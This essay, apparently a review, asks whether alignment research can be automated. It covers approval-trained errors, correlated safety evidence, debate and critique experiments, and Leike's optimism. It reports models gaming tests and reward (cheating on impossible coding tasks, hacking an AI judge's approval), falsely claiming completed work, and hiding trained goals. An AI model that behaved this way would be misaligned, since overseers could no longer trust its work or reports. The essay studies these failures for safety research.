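The most direct test of a safety assessment would be to release the system and see whether it causes serious harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict its effect in patients.

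Researchers who want to make AI more capable can move gradually from safe tests to direct ones. A developer who wants a model that makes money can test it with a virtual trading account, then with a real one, and finally by letting it try to raise a company's value. The financial and legal risks grow at each step, but the developer can usually survive a failure and try again. Even a vague judgement, such as whether a research idea is good, eventually affects benchmark scores. Alignment may have no such middle steps, since nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and correct the training.

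The first premise is therefore strong for catastrophic behaviour but weaker for ordinary faults such as sycophancy, which developers can observe in released models and correct. The note identifies two main disagreements: how much developers can learn from those corrections about far more capable systems, and how gradually models will change. One commenter on the note is reassured that progress has so far been rapid but continuous, with small gaps between releases. Small gaps make evidence from one model more relevant to the next, but they also mean more releases. If halving the gap only halves the chance of a serious error at each release, the total risk stays about the same.

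For the second premise, Bowkis and colleagues rely mostly on historical cases such as the aether, which show that experts can be wrong together but not how often. The Stanford studies provide more direct evidence, because reviewers there greatly overestimated how well the AI ideas would work. But people found that error by carrying out the ideas, and they can't safely test a release decision that way. Nobody has measured how often experts misjudge safety evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring it on questions that specialists can answer and other people can't, or on finished research projects that a model could not have seen in training.

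### What training for approval does to errors

Suppose an agent's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Suppose also that training reduces each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious errors | 80 | 8 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 18 |
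| Errors that reviewers catch | 74 | 9 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 26 | 17 |

The remaining errors are harder to find, as the third premise claims. Reviewers now catch 35% of errors, down from 74%. If they still assume they catch 74%, they will find nine errors and conclude that about three remain, when 17 do. The work has still improved, because reviewers missed 26 errors before. It would get worse only if training also taught the agent new errors that reviewers approve of.

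Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed this with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, approved of its answer. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. This is good evidence for the premise, though it comes from one subject and a judge that never changed, whereas people might notice that a system was exploiting their habits and adjust.

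Human researchers also want approval, from journals and funders, so they differ from AI agents only in degree. Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why agents' errors may be harder to find. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't, produce more work than anyone can read carefully, and may one day use arguments that no person can follow. The errors they cite from recent models are much cruder, and they accept that many of these are fairly easy to catch today. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

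### Ten studies that share an assumption

To illustrate the fourth premise, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how models acquire their character. If that theory is wrong, all ten may mislead in the same direction.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose each study comes out favourable with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it isn't. One favourable result then multiplies the odds of safety by 0.9/0.3 = 3, where the odds are the probability that the system is safe divided by the probability that it isn't. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. A laboratory that began with even odds would then put the chance that the system is unsafe at about one in 59,000.

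Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the common assumption is false, and that the studies then can't distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one, so each is favourable with probability 0.9 either way. A safe system still gets ten favourable results with probability 0.9¹⁰. An unsafe system gets them if the assumption is true and it is very lucky, or if the assumption is false and it is as lucky as a safe system. The odds are therefore multiplied by

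0.9¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 10.

The same laboratory should put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 9%. More studies of the same kind would hardly lower that figure, because three already multiply the odds that the system is safe by 7.5, and no number of them can multiply those odds by more than 1/0.1 = 10. Spreading the ten studies over different assumptions would lower it far more, if each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being false.

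| What the ten studies assume | Factor by which the odds of safety rise |
| --- | --- |
| One assumption behind all ten | 10 |
| Two assumptions, with five studies on each | 93 |
| Five assumptions, with two studies on each | 3,125 |
| A separate assumption behind each study | 9,537 |
| Nothing that could be false | 59,049 |

Testing the assumption also helps. If a laboratory reduces the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the factor for ten studies rises from 10 to about 100. A checker should therefore ask what the first ten studies have in common before commissioning an eleventh.

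A checker can easily see that two papers use the same technique, but can't always tell whether their writers share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' research to be more alike than human research because the agents share weights, training data and reward models. Using models from several companies may only partly solve this. The larger models in *rTaste* came from three companies, yet on one paper they all began with the same check.

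Bowkis and colleagues mention two ways to make the evidence easier to combine. Engineers who write safety cases can draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on which. Agents could also periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which the laboratory would score by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People would have less to read, but if the original studies shared a mistake, the best-scoring new studies would reproduce it.

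### Training on tasks that people can check

If people can't reliably grade a task, a developer can train an agent on a related task that they can grade and hope the skill transfers. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, the real task is to design an experiment that shows whether a model is honest, and the training task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Practising these predictions might teach the agent a lot about what makes models honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, it will learn to predict the results of poor tests.

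The developer also cannot directly check whether the skill transferred, because that would require grading the real task, which they cannot do. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how training generalises to predict the transfer, or find better ways to grade the real task, at least on a sample.

Models already write well, but this is weak evidence that training on checkable tasks will transfer to tasks that people judge badly. Some people cite it to support their expectation that training on more and more checkable tasks will improve judgement in general. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing, so developers can train models on it directly.

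The agents in *rTaste* forecast results fairly well but showed no clear skill at choosing experiments, which gives some reason to doubt that training a model to forecast would improve its choices. *rTaste* was not a training study, however, so it doesn't rule out such an improvement. A developer could test this by training a model to forecast, then having it choose among old experiments whose results experts already know. Even if its choices improved, the improvement might not extend to questions that no expert can answer.

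### Taking one question through a debate

Scalable oversight methods try to improve the grading itself. In decomposition, people split a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers. In critique, a second AI looks for faults in the first one's work. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

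Suppose that researchers trained a small model to hide a goal. They then built a probe, a program that reads a model's internal activity, and it detected the hidden goal in 95% of conversations. A laboratory wants to know how relevant this experiment is to its next agent. The judge makes the question more precise: if the next agent were scheming, would the probe have at least an even chance of detecting it? A debate might go like this:

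1. The judge reads a summary of the experiment and gives "yes" a probability of 70%.
2. The first debater argues for "yes" because the probe also worked on a model ten times larger. The second replies that both models learned their hidden goal from the same texts, so the probe may only recognise traces of those texts.
3. The first debater points to a further test on a model trained with different texts. The second says that those texts reused the phrase that activates the hidden goal.
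4. The judge opens the file of texts, finds the phrase and lowers the probability to 40%.

The judge had to check one file instead of the whole experiment, and might never have thought to look at it without the second debater. But no file can show whether a goal an agent developed by itself would look like one researchers had trained into a model, so the judge has to decide how much weight to give this doubt. Bowkis and colleagues use a question like this as their example of a subtask that still needs difficult judgement. Splitting up the problem helps if the remaining questions are easier than the original one, and they say nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

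The laboratory faces another problem when it combines the answers. In the original form of debate, the answers fit together like steps in a proof, so the conclusion follows if every step is right. A safety assessment combines probabilities instead. If a second experiment used the same training texts, its result would share the weakness that the debate exposed, and treating the two results as independent would repeat the mistake in the ten-study example. Bowkis and colleagues know of no satisfactory way to account for this dependence.

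### How well judges do with help

Most experiments on debate compare it with consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer that may be wrong. These experiments use questions with known answers, so they test whether debate leads judges to the truth, but not whether it helps with questions like the one about the probe.

The human results are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 significantly more accurately after debate (70.1% correct) than after consultancy. AI judges given human profiles and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. But in the two human studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people with special assistance did no better overall than people who simply consulted a model. Experts considered much of the AI-written guidance in the second study unhelpful, so the failure may reflect the quality of that guidance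 more than the value of assistance in general.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim in three short turns. Each judge below chose between two statements before and after the debate or consultation.

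| Judges | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, with debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, with one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, voting after debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, with debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, with debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate significantly improved people's judgements, but consultancy did not. However, the percentages imply that only 92 people judged alone after a debate, too few for their 57.6% accuracy to be reliably better than chance. The improvement was large partly because the group started below 50%. The voting result is more encouraging, though Carro and colleagues calculated it from judgements they had already collected. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before it and 62.2% after), so an institution with several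 judges can save time by having them vote separately. As in *TASTE*, judgements were more reliable when people felt confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, roughly the most confident quarter of judgements were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements.

The AI judges often knew the answers already, so debate could help little, and all of them are old models. The results still give reason for caution about panels. In some experiments, Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold true beliefs about a subject and others to hold false ones. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges running on different models, but in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the Claude panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. The result supports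 mixing models on a panel, though the mixed panels also had more varied instructions.

Skilful rhetoric can cancel the benefit of debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to include a misleading first impression, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. The rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was right or wrong. This shift is slightly larger than the 7.6 points by which Carro and colleagues' judges beat chance, although the tasks differ. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average rhetorical trick probably works less well, but a debater trained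 to win would learn to use the tricks that work.

Experiments with AI judges give a clearer idea of when criticism helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge whether stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems were right. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, on a measure that counts right and wrong answers equally. It made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

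Before relying on a critic, a checker can give the critic and the judge old research decisions with known outcomes. The checker can then see whether the critic finds more of the mistakes, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues haven't tested whether their explanation holds on fuzzy tasks, where the judge often has no counterexample to run.

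Debate also helped during training in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. They added a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected an answer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when they rewarded right answers directly, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. A developer without the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability would be valuable on research tasks.

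However, the method worked only with a limit on the length of critiques. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. That is usually enough space to point out a mathematical error, but it might not be enough to explain why an experiment on a small model is weak evidence about a much larger one.

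### Leike's optimism and the reply to it

Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", citing improvements in Anthropic's models during 2025. Models used as auditors found less bad behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 than in models released four months earlier, and even less in Opus 4.5. Fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one serious group of faults. He calls the auditing score very imperfect but says other tests and users' impressions are consistent with it.

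He also thinks that laboratories have an easier task than Bowkis and colleagues' argument suggests, because they only need a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That model can then work on aligning a superintelligence. People would be able to check such a model because its work would be in their own field. This fits his claim in an earlier 80,000 Hours interview that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research.

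That is probably true of much of the work of carrying out research, but less so of research decisions, as the expert reviews of proposals showed. Leike himself reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team spent a good part of 2025 on them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning. He also says current work is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

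A commenter on the essay objects that Leike's remedies assume people can find the fuzzy judgements and check them. An agent that writes a new program makes dozens of such judgements, including how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns to report. Because these judgements occur throughout the project, nobody can check them all separately. The commenter adds that human science corrects itself because independent groups make different mistakes, and that a field run by a few similar models would lose this protection.

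Many of these judgements probably don't matter, since two reasonable ways of plotting a result usually support the same conclusion. The strength of the objection depends on how many do matter. Suppose a project contains 200 small judgements, and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that changes the conclusion. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. A perfect review of a random tenth of the judgements would reduce it only to 84%. If each judgement instead has a 0.1% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one is 18%, and a laboratory could reduce it more by repeating the whole project independently than by reviewing individual judgements.

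Laboratories could measure part of this by taking finished projects, replacing one small choice at a time with an equally reasonable alternative, rerunning the work and counting how often the conclusion changes. That would show how many choices matter in projects whose results people can recompute, but not how often people misjudge what those results imply about a more capable system.
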